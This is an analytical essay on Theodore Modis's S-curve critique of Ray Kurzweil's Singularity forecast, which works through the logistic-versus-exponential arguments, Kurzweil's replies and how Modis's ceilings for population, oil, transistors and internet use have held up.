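# Theodore Modis's "The Singularity Myth": the S-curve argument against Ray Kurzweil's exponentials

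## Kurzweil's exponential curves and Modis's objections to the fits

*The Singularity Myth* (2006) is a critique by Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil had argued that the power of information technology grows exponentially and that this growth will irreversibly transform human life by 2045. Modis answered that nothing real grows exponentially for long. He held that growth in nature and society follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, is fastest halfway to its ceiling, and then levels off. He estimated that the ceilings of Kurzweil's trends are less than 100 times the level at which growth begins to look explosive. In a reply published alongside Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Kurzweil argued that new technologies take over when old ones reach their limits.

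### Kurzweil's thesis and the date 2045

Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He derives it from his "law of accelerating returns". He argues that the capacity of information technologies and their price-performance, the amount of computation a fixed sum buys, both grow exponentially and continue to do so as one technology replaces another.

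Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of forty-nine computing machines from across the twentieth century, plotted by instructions per second per thousand constant dollars. The machines span five successive technologies (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits), yet the points form one rising band. He also presents many other series. For example, a dollar bought one transistor in 1968 and about ten million in 2002, and the cost of sequencing one base pair of DNA fell from about ten dollars in 1990 to a couple of pennies in 2004.

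Kurzweil also claims that the rate of exponential growth is rising. By his count, the price-performance of computing doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and about every year by 2005. He calls this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate also rises exponentially. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, a plain exponential is a straight line and a double exponential bends upward.

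Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045 by projecting how much computing power the world will buy each year. He estimates that 10^16 calculations per second are enough to do what one human brain does, so ten billion brains amount to 10^26. In the early 2030s, he projects, a thousand dollars will buy 10^17 calculations per second, and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Since a trillion dollars is a billion times a thousand dollars, one year's new machines will supply at least 10^26 calculations per second, roughly the capacity of all living human brains. He does not count this as the Singularity, because it only matches human capacity. By the mid-2040s, he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10^26 calculations per second, so a year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil treats such hardware as necessary but not sufficient,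 and expects the software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain.

This calculation depends heavily on growth speeding up. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes about thirty doublings, and Kurzweil allows twelve to fifteen years for them, or one every five or six months. At the yearly doubling he reported for 2005, they would take thirty years, and the threshold would move to the early 2060s. The date is slightly uncertain even within the book, since in the appendix Kurzweil uses a formula fitted to twentieth-century machines and calculates that a thousand dollars will buy 10^26 calculations per second only around 2049.

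In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. The technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked the idea of a technological singularity on that ground in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on his site The Technium. Kelly argued that an exponential seems about to shoot up to infinity whenever someone draws it, so Benjamin Franklin, charting progress in 1800, would have expected the explosion that year.

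Kurzweil answered on 3 May 2006, in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, that he had never meant the singularity to be a point of infinity. His metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, which an outside observer can hardly see past even though densities there are finite. He granted that an exponential looks the same everywhere along its length, but wrote that its consequences change. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, went from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared; the same doubling from 10 million nodes was far more transformative. The book's epilogue had already ruled out infinite values and put the computing capacity of the whole universe at about 10^90 calculations per second.

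To refute Kurzweil, then, a critic has to show that the ceiling is low, not just that real quantities never become infinite. Kurzweil's reply to Kelly in effect concedes that a good fit is not enough for a forecast. He accepts extending a straight line only on a chart with an evenly spaced time axis and a logarithmic scale for the quantity, and only if the technologies needed to continue the trend are available and will not saturate.

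### Modis and the review

According to his author biography for *Fortune Favors the Bold*, Modis was born in Greece, took a doctorate in physics at Columbia University and did research at the Brookhaven laboratory and at CERN. He then worked for ten years as a management-science consultant at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation before founding his own firm, Growth Dynamics. He specialises in S-curves and applies them widely. In his earlier book *Predictions*, according to Publishers Weekly's review, he discusses product life cycles and tourism, and suggests that Mozart may have exhausted his creative potential at 35.

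Modis later recalled that in 2005 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked him and four other members of its editorial board to review Kurzweil's book. The reviews appeared in 2006 in volume 73, issue 2, pages 104 to 112. The preprint record for Modis's piece, dated 31 December 2005, gives the title as *The Singularity Myth*. In a later abstract, *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis cites the piece as "Critique of the Singularity Thesis", part of a set of reviews under the name of R. U. Ayres.

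"The Singularity Myth" is bad-tempered. Modis calls the work of Kurzweil and his followers "para-science" and accuses them of neglecting natural laws, precise definitions, data checks and uncertainty estimates. Modis himself had compiled some of the data, the lists of evolutionary milestones in Kurzweil's first chapter. He admits that he got fed up and stopped reading around page 150, though he knew that Kurzweil discusses limits later in the book.

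### The exponential and the logistic

An exponential quantity grows by the same percentage in every period of equal length. Its value at time t is X(t) = X0 e^(rt), where X0 is the starting value and r is the growth rate. It doubles every 0.69/r years and has no ceiling.

The logistic curve is, with the Gompertz curve, one of the two S-curves that technology forecasters use most, according to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024). Its formula is

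X(t) = M / (1 + e^(-a(t - t0)))

Here M is the ceiling, t0 is the time at which the quantity reaches half of M, and a is the steepness of the rise. Modis states the underlying law as a rate of growth proportional to both the growth already achieved and the growth still remaining, or dX/dt = (a/M) × X × (M - X).

A rumour spreads through a town when someone who has heard it meets someone who has not, so both factors matter. It spreads fastest when half the town knows, because at first few people can pass it on and later few remain to hear it. A rabbit population in a fenced field grows in much the same way, limited by the number of parents at the start and by the spare grass at the end.

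Long before the midpoint, the term e^(-a(t - t0)) is far larger than 1, so the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the formula reduces to X ≈ M e^(a(t - t0)). That is an exponential with growth rate a. Modis draws the two curves together for a ceiling of 100, a steepness of 0.1 and a midpoint at time 50, and his formulas give these values:

| Time | Logistic | Matching exponential |
|---|---|---|
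| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 70 | 88 | 739 |
| 100 | 99 | 14,841 |

Up to time 20 the curves differ by at most 5 percent, so anyone with slightly noisy data would struggle to tell them apart. That person also couldn't determine the ceiling, because a logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint near time 73 also starts at 0.67 and reaches about 5.0 at time 20. Early data determine the steepness well enough, but they barely constrain the height of the ceiling.

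Modis insists that natural growth follows a logistic curve and that an exponential is only the early part of that curve. "Nothing in nature follows a pure exponential", he writes. Even explosions, he says, have a beginning, a maturity and an end when examined closely. He also complains that Kurzweil mocks forecasters for extending straight lines on ordinary graph paper, then does the same on logarithmic paper.

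### What a high R-squared is worth

Kurzweil reports R-squared for his exponential fits, and Modis objects to his using it as a measure of their quality. R-squared here is the square of the correlation coefficient. A value near 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together, but their values can still be far apart. Modis's example is a pair of straight lines, one steep and the other nearly flat. Their R-squared is 1.000 because a constant change in one always goes with a constant change in the other, yet the flat line describes the steep one very badly. Modis would judge a fit by the sum of the squared differences between curve and data, or by chi-square per degree of freedom, which also accounts for measurement error and the number of adjustable parameters.

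The example is correct, but it exaggerates the danger. Least squares, the usual fitting procedure, picks the slope and height that minimize the differences, so it would never return the flat line. The more serious weakness of R-squared is that it is high for almost any steady rise. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of a perfect logistic, from about one 22,000th of its ceiling up to the halfway point, gives an R-squared of about 0.999, even though the percentage growth rate has fallen by half by the end. Such a high R-squared therefore cannot rule out an S-curve, even one whose growth is already slowing.

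In 2012, Modis fitted both a logistic and an exponential to the gross domestic product of the United States, which Kurzweil had presented as an exponential. The logistic fit better, with a chi-square of 1,112 compared with 3,250 for the exponential. An exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling, so the logistic can never fit worse, but a threefold gap suggests that growth had been slowing. However, national output is not an information technology, and *The Singularity Myth* contains no such comparison for calculations per second per dollar, the measure on which the 2045 date depends.

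Other evidence for exponentials does not depend on Kurzweil's R-squared values. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) draws on a series of studies, beginning with Gordon Moore's of 1965, and concludes that the record performance of a technology follows a noisy exponential over the long term. According to the paper, short stretches can look like S-curves, but the pattern does not hold up. This counts against Modis's argument but does not fully support Kurzweil's, because the studies find constant yearly rates of improvement and his date for the singularity requires rising ones.

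The R-squared objection therefore removes one credential from Kurzweil's charts. It gives no reason to think that computing has come anywhere near a ceiling.

### Dividing performance by price

Modis thinks the double exponential matches reality even less than the simple exponential does. He says Kurzweil finds it only when dividing by price, as in calculations per second per thousand dollars. Processor performance rises along one logistic and processor cost falls along another. Their ratio need not be a double exponential and, depending on the parameters, can easily grow more slowly than a simple exponential. Modis would estimate each logistic separately and then take the ratio.

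The algebra bears him out. Let performance P rise towards a ceiling M with steepness a, and let price C fall from a starting level C0 towards zero with steepness b. The proportional growth rate of P/C is then

a(1 - P/M) + b(1 - C/C0)

At the start P is small and C is close to C0, so the rate is about a. If the price starts to fall while performance is still far below its ceiling, the rate rises towards a + b, and the line on a logarithmic chart bends upward as Kurzweil's does. If performance approaches its ceiling first, the rate drops. The rate can never exceed a + b, whereas in a true double exponential it rises without limit. A century of upward bending is therefore weak evidence that the bending will continue.

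But Modis leaves out Kurzweil's own explanation, that better computers attract more resources to making still better ones. Kurzweil turns this into equations in his appendix. He assumes that computing power per unit cost is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together these assumptions give a simple exponential. He then lets the resources devoted to computation grow exponentially too and multiplies the growth rate of knowledge by those resources, which gives a double exponential.

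The derivation's weak point is its assumption that resources keep growing. If they stop, the equations give only a plain exponential. Kurzweil's calculation of the 2045 date holds annual spending at about a trillion dollars from 2030 to the mid-2040s, which is hard to reconcile with the derivation unless "resources" means something other than money.

The historical acceleration is probably real. *What Next?* (1999), a paper on research goals for information technology, reports that performance per price doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. These figures are also divided by price, so they do not answer Modis's objection. The paper also describes three separate growth curves, each with its own steady rate, whereas Kurzweil sees one smoothly accelerating curve. Two changes in growth rate are weak evidence for a law about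 the next forty years.

This objection weakens Kurzweil's case more than the other one, because without the rising rate his threshold moves back by well over a decade. But that is only a delay, and Modis's own model doesn't put a limit on price-performance. If the price falls towards zero along a logistic curve, it eventually halves at regular intervals, so the ratio P/C keeps growing exponentially, at rate b, even after performance stops improving. Price-performance reaches a ceiling only if the price also has a floor above zero.

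## The argument that the ceiling is near

Modis's central argument puts a limit on Kurzweil's trends without fitting a curve to any computing data. Kurzweil concedes that his exponentials will eventually turn into S-curves, but he places the turn so far ahead that it hardly matters. Modis answers that an S-curve has reference points, which an exponential lacks, so anyone who accepts that there is a ceiling should try to estimate how far away it is. He does this with what Kurzweil calls the "knee" of the curve, the stage at which an exponential begins to look explosive. The argument runs:

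1. All real growth follows a logistic curve, so every exponential trend has a ceiling.
2. Kurzweil says that many technological trends are now approaching their knee.
3. In well-documented cases, the knee lies at 3 to 28 percent of the ceiling.
4. Therefore these trends have less than a factor of 100 left to grow.

A knee at 3 percent leaves room for growth by a factor of about 30. Modis states the limit as 100 to be generous.

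### The three cases

World population followed a nearly perfect logistic curve during the twentieth century, and Modis fits it with a ceiling of 9 billion. He dates the population explosion to about 1950, when there were 2.5 billion people, or 28 percent of the ceiling. Some historians date it to the middle of the seventeenth century, when there were about 700 million, which would put the knee of the curve at 8 percent of the ceiling.

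His second case is cumulative oil production in the United States since 1859, when commercial production began. Output picked up in the early twentieth century, and Modis places the knee at 10 percent of the ceiling.

The third case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The count for Intel's processors had doubled every two years since the early 1970s and showed no sign of levelling off, so Modis could not estimate a ceiling from the curve. He relied instead on Gordon Moore, who expected finite limits, "but not before we get through five generations". Five doublings multiply the count by 32. Since growth should slow as the limit approaches, Modis puts the factor at about 30, which places the processors of 2005 at around 3 percent of their ceiling.

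This last case, the transistors, assumes the ceiling it is supposed to reveal. Modis also uses Moore's "not before" as a maximum on future growth, although it sets a minimum. By Modis's account in 2012, Moore had expected five more generations in 1995 and still expected another three. Without the transistors, the rule rests on two series, population and oil. Neither is an information technology, as Kurzweil objected in his reply to Modis.

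### The ceiling for supercomputers

Modis applies the rule to Kurzweil's chart of supercomputer power. If the trend continues until 2045, which Modis doubts, the fastest machines will then perform 6 × 10^23 operations per second. He treats 2045 as the knee, allows further growth by a factor of less than 100, and concludes that computing power will never reach 10^25. Kurzweil forecasts 10^50 and beyond. Modis's rule should give a limit of 6 × 10^25, but this error is small compared with the gap of about 25 orders of magnitude between his limit and Kurzweil's forecast.

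The choice of date matters much more, because Modis places the knee at 2045, which lets the exponential run until the year of the Singularity. A single machine at 6 × 10^23 would match 60 million brains by Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's capacity. So even if Modis's ceiling is right, it rules out only the more distant forecasts in Kurzweil's book.

The S-curve argument rules out a Singularity in 2045 only if the curve's knee lies in the present. Modis places it there when he dates future milestones, but supercomputers have already passed the limit this implies. The fastest machine of 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L, ran at about 2.8 × 10^14 operations per second, so a limit of a hundred times that speed would be 2.8 × 10^16. In 2022 the Frontier machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reached 1.1 × 10^18, about 3,900 times Blue Gene/L's speed.

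### A knee that moves with the graph

The rule can produce such different ceilings because an exponential has no knee. Modis himself shows this in the same paper by drawing one exponential four times with different vertical scales, which moves the apparent knee from time 70 to time 7. He concludes that a knee is only a level that most observers consider high, and calls this a source of bias.

That is a fair criticism of Kurzweil, but it weakens Modis's own argument at least as much. With a growth rate of 0.1 per unit of time, the exponential is about 540 times as high at time 70 as at time 7. Since the landmark can shift by a factor of 540, Modis can't use it to show that less than a factor of 100 remains.

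Modis uses a different test to locate the knee in each case, which is a problem for all three. For population he asks when the explosion began, for oil he asks when production picked up, and for transistors he accepts Kurzweil's claim that the knee is close. For population alone, two defensible dates for the start of the explosion give shares that differ by a factor of more than three.

### The 2012 revision

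In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis tries to give the knee a firmer definition. He asks when a logistic curve departs noticeably from the exponential that it resembled early on. Let p be the share of the ceiling M that the logistic has reached. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

e^(a(t - t0)) = p / (1 - p)

The matching exponential is M times this, so when the logistic stands at Mp, the exponential stands at Mp/(1 - p), which is 1/(1 - p) times as high. The gap, as a proportion of the logistic, is therefore

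1/(1 - p) - 1 = p/(1 - p)

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential above logistic by | Ceiling as a multiple of current level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3% | 3.1% | 33 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 10 |
| 13% | 14.9% | 7.7 |
| 28% | 38.9% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

Modis's own table follows this formula, although his text describes the gaps as fractions of the ceiling.

He expects most readers to agree that a gap of 15 percent is too large to miss, so the knee can come no later than 13 percent of the ceiling. He bases the earliest position on infant mortality. Rabbits can still eat a seedling less than a tenth of the height of the full-grown tree, and he argues that a growth process that has covered less than 10 percent of its range likewise cannot have a very serious impact on society. In his abstract *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis concludes that a trend near its knee can still grow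 by a factor of 7 to 10.

He also reworks the three cases. He moves the oil knee to the early 1930s, by which time cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport, and this lowers its share to 7 percent. Moore now expects three more doublings, a factor of 8, so transistors rise to 12.5 percent. Population stays at 8 percent, and he drops the 1950 knee at 28 percent. The new range of 7 to 13 percent allows further growth by a factor of 14 at most. Modis says the cases corroborate his lower limit of about 10 percent, though two of the three fall below it.

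The 15 percent threshold is mathematically correct, but it sets a minimum on the remaining growth, not a maximum. An observer who sees no departure from an exponential can infer that the trend is below about 13 percent of its ceiling, so at least a sevenfold increase remains. The trend could just as well be at 1 percent of its ceiling, or at a millionth. Only the seedling analogy supports a low ceiling, and it depends on confusing a technology's share of its future maximum with its present size. Computers affect society through what they can do now, however much they later improve.

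The threshold is also a choice. In *The ‘b’S’ Knees*, Levinson (2026) classifies rules for dividing an S-curve into stages, and treats those that select a fixed percentile as conventions, distinct from rules based on the curve's shape. Someone with noisier data than Modis might not notice a departure until 20 or 30 percent.

### Estimating a ceiling from early data

A forecaster could ignore the knee and fit a logistic curve directly to the data. This works well late in the process but badly early on, when the logistic and the exponential are still almost identical.

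In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it unfolded. Until the real midpoint arrived, the estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast. Estimates of the ceiling likewise tend to be about twice the current level, whatever the true ceiling is. They advise treating an estimate made before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth meets strong resistance from the start. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) found that a fit using only points before the midpoint may fail completely or leave wide errors.

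More precise data would not always reveal the ceiling. A logistic curve's growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached, but other S-curves slow later. Sandberg and colleagues construct one that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from the first half would not show where it ends. On this curve, Modis's 15 percent gap does not appear at 13 percent of the ceiling, because there is no gap until 50 percent. His first premise therefore has to be that growth is logistic, since the weaker claim that all growth ends, which Kurzweil accepts, is not enough.

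For that stronger claim, Modis (2007) says in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that a forecaster needs a well-defined "species" that can multiply and that competes for a limited resource, like rabbits in a fenced field. Failing that, the data should already fit a large section of an S-curve. Computing power per dollar does not obviously meet either condition. The machines have passed through five technologies, Modis names no resource that they are using up, and he shows no bend in the data.

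Modis has also studied how uncertain fitted ceilings are. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Modis ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data. When the data covered at least half of the S-curve and each point was accurate to better than 10 percent, the error in the ceiling was under 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. That bound doesn't cover trends at a knee, which have by definition completed much less than half of their curve. In 2007 Modis added that every fitting program is biased toward a low ceiling. He usually makes several fits and keeps the highest, but even so his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates proved 18 percent too low ten years later.

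The best illustration comes from Modis's own work on population. When he fits a logistic to world population from the year 0 to 2000, the ceiling comes out at 1,750 billion people, plus or minus up to 75 percent. Even the bottom of that range is almost fifty times the 9 billion he gets from fitting the twentieth century alone. He also says the population has reached 23 percent of the higher ceiling, which cannot be right, since six billion is about 0.3 percent of 1,750 billion. Modis suggests that further S-curves might follow the present one, and cites a calculation by the physicist Cesare Marchetti that the Earth could support about a trillion people. If the ceiling were that high, the 2.5 billion people of 1950 would be well under 1 percent of it, and the population knee would break the factor-of-100 rule.

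### How the three ceilings have held up

Population is Modis's strongest example. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts world population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, 14 percent above his ceiling. The actual peak may be closer to his figure. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that fertility has probably fallen below replacement worldwide for the first time in history. Their model projects a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

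The two projections differ mainly over how fast birth rates will keep falling. Both have the population shrinking after its peak, whereas a logistic stays at its ceiling, so the logistic will eventually fail even if 9 billion is the right peak. The choice of projection barely affects the knee argument. Using a ceiling of 10.3 billion instead of 9 billion moves the knee from 28 to 24 percent of the ceiling, or from 8 to 7 percent on the earlier dating.

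The oil forecast has gone badly wrong. If cumulative production follows a logistic curve, annual production follows a bell curve that peaks at the midpoint and then falls as steeply as it rose. Modis's 2012 curve reaches 7 percent of its ceiling in the early 1930s and about 20 percent in 1951. A logistic through those points has its midpoint around 1973, which implies that annual output in 2025 should be roughly a seventh of the peak.

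This looked right for decades. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil output would peak around 1970. Output reached 9.6 million barrels a day that year and then declined, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) report *Crude Oil Production and Crude Oil Well Productivity, Selected Years, 1954-2010*. But drillers then learned to extract oil from shale, and output rose to a record 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, according to EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026). The agency expects 14.2 million in 2027, according to JPT's *US crude output hits new high in 2025* (2026).

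Cumulative production also does not fit Modis's curve, which left only about 5 percent of all American oil to be pumped after 2018. His chart stops at 250 billion barrels, so 5 percent would be 13 billion at most. The annual figures in EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition* add up to 26.7 billion for 2019 to 2024 alone.

Modis could answer that shale is a new process with its own curve. In 2007 he wrote that an S-curve forecast holds only under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period covered by the data. But then the ceiling holds only until somebody finds a new method, which is what Kurzweil says about computing. If the true ceiling for oil were twice as high as Modis thought, the knee would fall at 3.5 percent of it, leaving a factor of about 28 between the knee and the ceiling. That is within his factor-of-100 rule but above the tighter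 limit of 14 that he set in 2012.

Transistor counts have exceeded both limits. The largest Intel processor on sale in 2005, a version of the Itanium 2, had 592 million transistors, so five more doublings would give about 19 billion. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012, which Modis marks on his revised chart, had 3.1 billion, and three more doublings would give about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, released in 2023, has 92 billion, about 155 times as many as the Itanium 2. Apple's M3 Ultra has 184 billion, but it links two chips in one package, so the single-chip M3 Max is the fair comparison.

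The comparison is imperfect because Modis tracked Intel's processors and the M3 Max also contains a large graphics processor. Modis was right that growth would slow. From the Itanium 2 to the M3 Max, the transistor count doubled about every 2.6 years instead of every two. But he constrained his 2012 curve to level off by the late 2020s rather than deriving its ceiling from the data.

The transistor count also undercuts the seedling analogy. The ceiling is at least as high as the M3 Max's count, so the processors of 2005 had reached at most 0.6 percent of it, below the 10 percent that Modis considers necessary for a serious impact on society. Yet by then banks, airlines and telephone networks already ran on computers, and about a billion people used the Internet.

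## Kurzweil's reply: new technologies extend the trend

Kurzweil seems never to have answered *The Singularity Myth*. The index of the journal's 2006 volume, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change 2006* (2006), lists Robert Ayres, Ted Gordon, Modis, Tessaleno Devezas and Joseph Coates as discussing Kurzweil's book, but has no entry for Kurzweil himself. He replied six years later, in a commentary that follows Modis's enlarged essay, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. The commentary addresses only this later essay, in which Modis had lowered his estimate of the remaining growth from a factor of 100 to about 10. In *Review by Hal Linstone*, Linstone (2013), the journal's editor in chief, called the essay excellent and the response interesting.

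### Paradigms and the trend across them

Kurzweil replies that his own book makes Modis's point about S-curves in almost the same language, and that Modis misrepresents him as believing every exponential goes on forever. He uses "paradigm" for one method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. Each paradigm grows slowly, then rapidly, then levels off as engineers exhaust its potential. A new one then takes over, so the series of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential.

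Kurzweil's law therefore describes calculations per second per constant dollar, not the progress of any one device. Engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller, and then transistors replaced the tubes. Integrated circuits followed, and Moore's law describes only those. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional chips to come next, and in 2012 he pointed to image sensors and memory chips that already stacked their circuits in layers.

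The complaint is partly fair. Modis's 2006 paper does not discuss successive paradigms, although Kurzweil's chart of them falls between two pages of the book that Modis cites, 64 and 71. Because Modis stopped around page 150, he also read only the first few pages of the chapter on reverse-engineering the brain, which Kurzweil calls his primary thesis. Kurzweil often makes this complaint. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) said that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen also appeared not to have read the book.

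Kurzweil also rejects most of Modis's examples, because population, GDP, car accidents, AIDS cases and nuclear power are not information technologies. Modis's method did work for AIDS. He fitted an S-curve to American data up to 1988 and forecast that AIDS would level off at 2.3 percent of all deaths. By 1995 the share had leveled off near that figure, although others had feared catastrophe. But this success may not carry over to computing, which has no obvious counterpart to the finite number of people at risk from a virus.

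However, Kurzweil's defence is narrower than the claim in his book, where he wrote that the law applies to "all of technology, indeed to any evolutionary process" and charted American GDP as an exponential. Modis was entitled to test that chart. If the law covers only information technologies, then trends elsewhere can neither refute nor support it.

### Software and the limits of physics

Modis writes that "singularitarians" measure intelligence by speed of calculation. Kurzweil replies that about a hundred pages of his book deal with software, which improves too. His example comes from Martin Grötschel, a German expert in optimization. With the computers and methods of 1988, a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve. By 2003 it took about a minute, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors account for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about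 43,000.

That is a doubling roughly every eighteen months from hardware and every year from algorithms. The example shows that better algorithms can extend what computers can do even after hardware reaches a limit. If algorithms improved this much everywhere, computers could solve problems millions of times faster with hardware only a hundred times faster. But one planning problem can't establish a general rate, and some algorithms were close to the best possible decades ago. A steady gain in one kind of calculation also doesn't show how fast software approaches human intelligence.

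Kurzweil also accepts an ultimate limit on hardware, which he derives from the matter and energy needed to compute, store or transmit a bit. He estimates the remaining improvement in price-performance at "trillions fold" and notes that computing has already improved by that much since it began.

Modis's factor of 100 amounts to about seven doublings, and Kurzweil's factor of a trillion to about forty. At one doubling a year, growth would end after about seven years with Modis's factor and about forty with Kurzweil's. Modis infers his factor from a few other growth processes, whereas Kurzweil's is the most the laws of physics permit. Engineers may find long before reaching that limit that no affordable method gets them any closer.

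### Envelope curves

Modis has a better answer outside his 2006 paper to Kurzweil's argument that new technologies extend the trend. He says that small S-curves together trace a larger S-curve, called the envelope, which also levels off. Scientists discovered the stable chemical elements over three centuries in four waves of growth, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In each case, the waves together followed one large S-curve.

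Kurzweil dismisses Modis's argument as irrelevant and points to the record of computing, where new paradigms have kept the trend going. The dismissal is too quick, because the first half of an envelope of S-curves would also show a long record of growth. But Modis's examples don't show that computing is close to its ceiling, since they involve things that are plainly finite in number, such as stable elements and Italian towns worth connecting. Kurzweil himself accepts a physical limit, which is the ceiling of an envelope, so the two men disagree about how high the ceiling is, not whether there is one.

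A little algebra shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that a new technology arrives every T years, that each has a ceiling k times as high as the last, and that all have the same steepness a. Total performance is then the sum, over every whole number n, of

k^n / (1 + e^(-a(t - nT)))

The sum is finite as long as aT is greater than the natural logarithm of k. Moving forward by T years only renumbers the terms, so the total multiplies by exactly k every T years without end, although every technology in it levels off. If each new ceiling is higher by a smaller factor than the one before, the total's growth slows and the total can itself become an S-curve. Whether the exponential trend continues therefore depends on how much better each new technology can be than the last, not on the shape of the individual curves.

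### Slow periods between the curves

Modis's second answer is that growth pauses between one S-curve and the next. In his abstract *There Will Be No Singularity*, he grants that a new curve may begin where the old one ends, but says that "things" regroup during the lulls. He expects slow periods to last roughly as long as fast ones. For microchips and PC operating systems, he forecast a lull of about twenty years, with new S-curves perhaps starting around 2030.

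Whether there is a lull depends on how much the curves overlap. In the sum above, suppose a new technology arrives every twenty years with a ceiling 100 times as high as the last, so that growth averages about 26 percent a year. If each technology takes about nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, growth falls to about 7 percent a year between generations. If each takes about fifteen years, the next is already growing when the last one slows, and growth stays between roughly 22 and 30 percent. Lulls therefore aren't inevitable, but they do occur. Kurzweil's book contains an example with visible steps, the bandwidth of the Internet's main connections.

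Modis also claims that an observer can work out how full the envelope is from the life cycles of the small curves inside it. In his model these are longest in the middle of the envelope and shorter towards both ends:

| Life cycle, relative to the longest | Share of ceiling, first half | Share of ceiling, second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.41 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 13% | 87% |
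| 0.17 | 3% | 97% |

Shortening life cycles therefore mean that the envelope is past its midpoint. Modis imagines a worker on a computer maker's loading dock who notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. The worker could conclude that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted. Kurzweil makes a similar observation, that the telephone took about half a century to reach wide use and the mobile phone only a decade, but he concludes that progress is speeding up.

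Computing fits neither reading well. Vacuum tubes and discrete transistors each led for roughly ten to twenty years, while integrated circuits have led since about 1970. If the longest life cycle is the current one, Modis's model puts computing at or before the middle of its envelope. But a paradigm that lasts more than half a century also fits poorly with Kurzweil's claim that the time needed to adopt a new paradigm halves every decade.

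Modis applied his rule to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had gone longest without a successor, Vista lasted 57 percent as long, and he expected Windows 7 to last 53 percent as long. He concluded that Windows technology would be 69 to 80 percent exhausted by 2012 and reach its end by the late 2020s. If so, the life cycles should have kept shrinking, but Windows 10 went more than six years before Microsoft released Windows 11 in October 2021, longer than XP's five. In the same passage, Modis says that life cycles lengthen as an industry matures, which contradicts his table.

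Modis suggests one reason the overall trend in computing would level off, which is that people will stop wanting more. He observes that nobody now asks for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators, though early users would not have expected that. So far, demand for computing has grown instead. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the leading AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024.

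### The internet and GDP forecasts

Modis made two forecasts of slowing growth that can now be checked. Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, put internet use at 68 percent of the population in the United States, 45 percent in Europe and 8 percent elsewhere. He declared the boom over and wrote that significant growth in the rest of the world would have to wait "a couple of decades". His view was reasonable at the time. Ipsos' *Internet Adoption Slowing* reported that the online population in twelve large markets grew by only 5 percent in 2005, after 20 percent in 2004.

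In 2012 he wrote that the United States had already reached its ceiling of 72 percent, that the European Union would not rise much above 67 percent, and that the rest of the world would go from 18 to 33 percent in ten years. He expected a further wave in Africa, China and India, but only after a long period of building infrastructure.

The American forecast was somewhat too low. The US Commerce Department's survey found that 83 percent of people aged three and over used the internet in 2023. In the European Union, the share is now above 90 percent. The forecast for everyone else was far too low. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, estimates that 6 billion people, or about 74 percent of the world's population, were online in 2025. Outside the United States and the European Union, the share is about 70 percent, more than twice the ceiling Modis expected.

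The number of internet users grew without a lull, from about 1 billion in 2005 to about 3 billion in 2015, and then doubled. Modis had assumed that poor countries would first need a lot of slow preparatory work, but mobile phones gave people access without a computer or a fixed line. One technology took over from another before growth stalled, much as Kurzweil describes.

Kurzweil is right that the number of users must level off and that bits are a better measure of communication. But growth in bits has slowed as well. In his 2005 book he reported that internet traffic was doubling every year. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, measured growth of about 17 percent in 2024.

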